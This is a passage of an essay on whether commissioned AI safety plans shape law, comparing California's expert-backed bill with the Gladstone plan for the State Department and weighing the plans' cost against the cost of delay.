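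Advice from outside experts can also help a politician justify a decision. Newsom vetoed Wiener's first AI safety bill in 2024 and signed the second a year later. The second bill imposed lighter requirements on developers, which may have been enough to change his mind, but he could also say that the bill followed advice from experts he had chosen.

The argument against these plans is that governments often act through other channels. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it adapted existing export law rather than following any of the five plans. Official plans also have an advantage over outside ones. President Trump signed three executive orders carrying out parts of the 2025 White House plan on the day he released it, according to IAPP. The orders covered "woke AI", permits for data centres and exports of American AI, but not the safety measures compared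 here.

The record suggests that a commissioned plan is most likely to affect the law when a legislator already has a suitable bill and the plan's client can sign it into law, as in California. The Gladstone plan had neither advantage. Its client, the State Department, cannot create a domestic regulator, and Congress had no bill ready to carry out the full programme.

Such plans can be worth the money even if few succeed. The Gladstone contract cost $250,000, so it would pay for itself if it had a 1 in 400,000 chance of preventing a $100 billion catastrophe. But a government can order a plan to put off a decision, and the delay may cost more than the plan. If waiting a year for advice raised the chance of that catastrophe by even 0.1 percentage points, the expected cost would be $100 million, 400 times the price of the contract.
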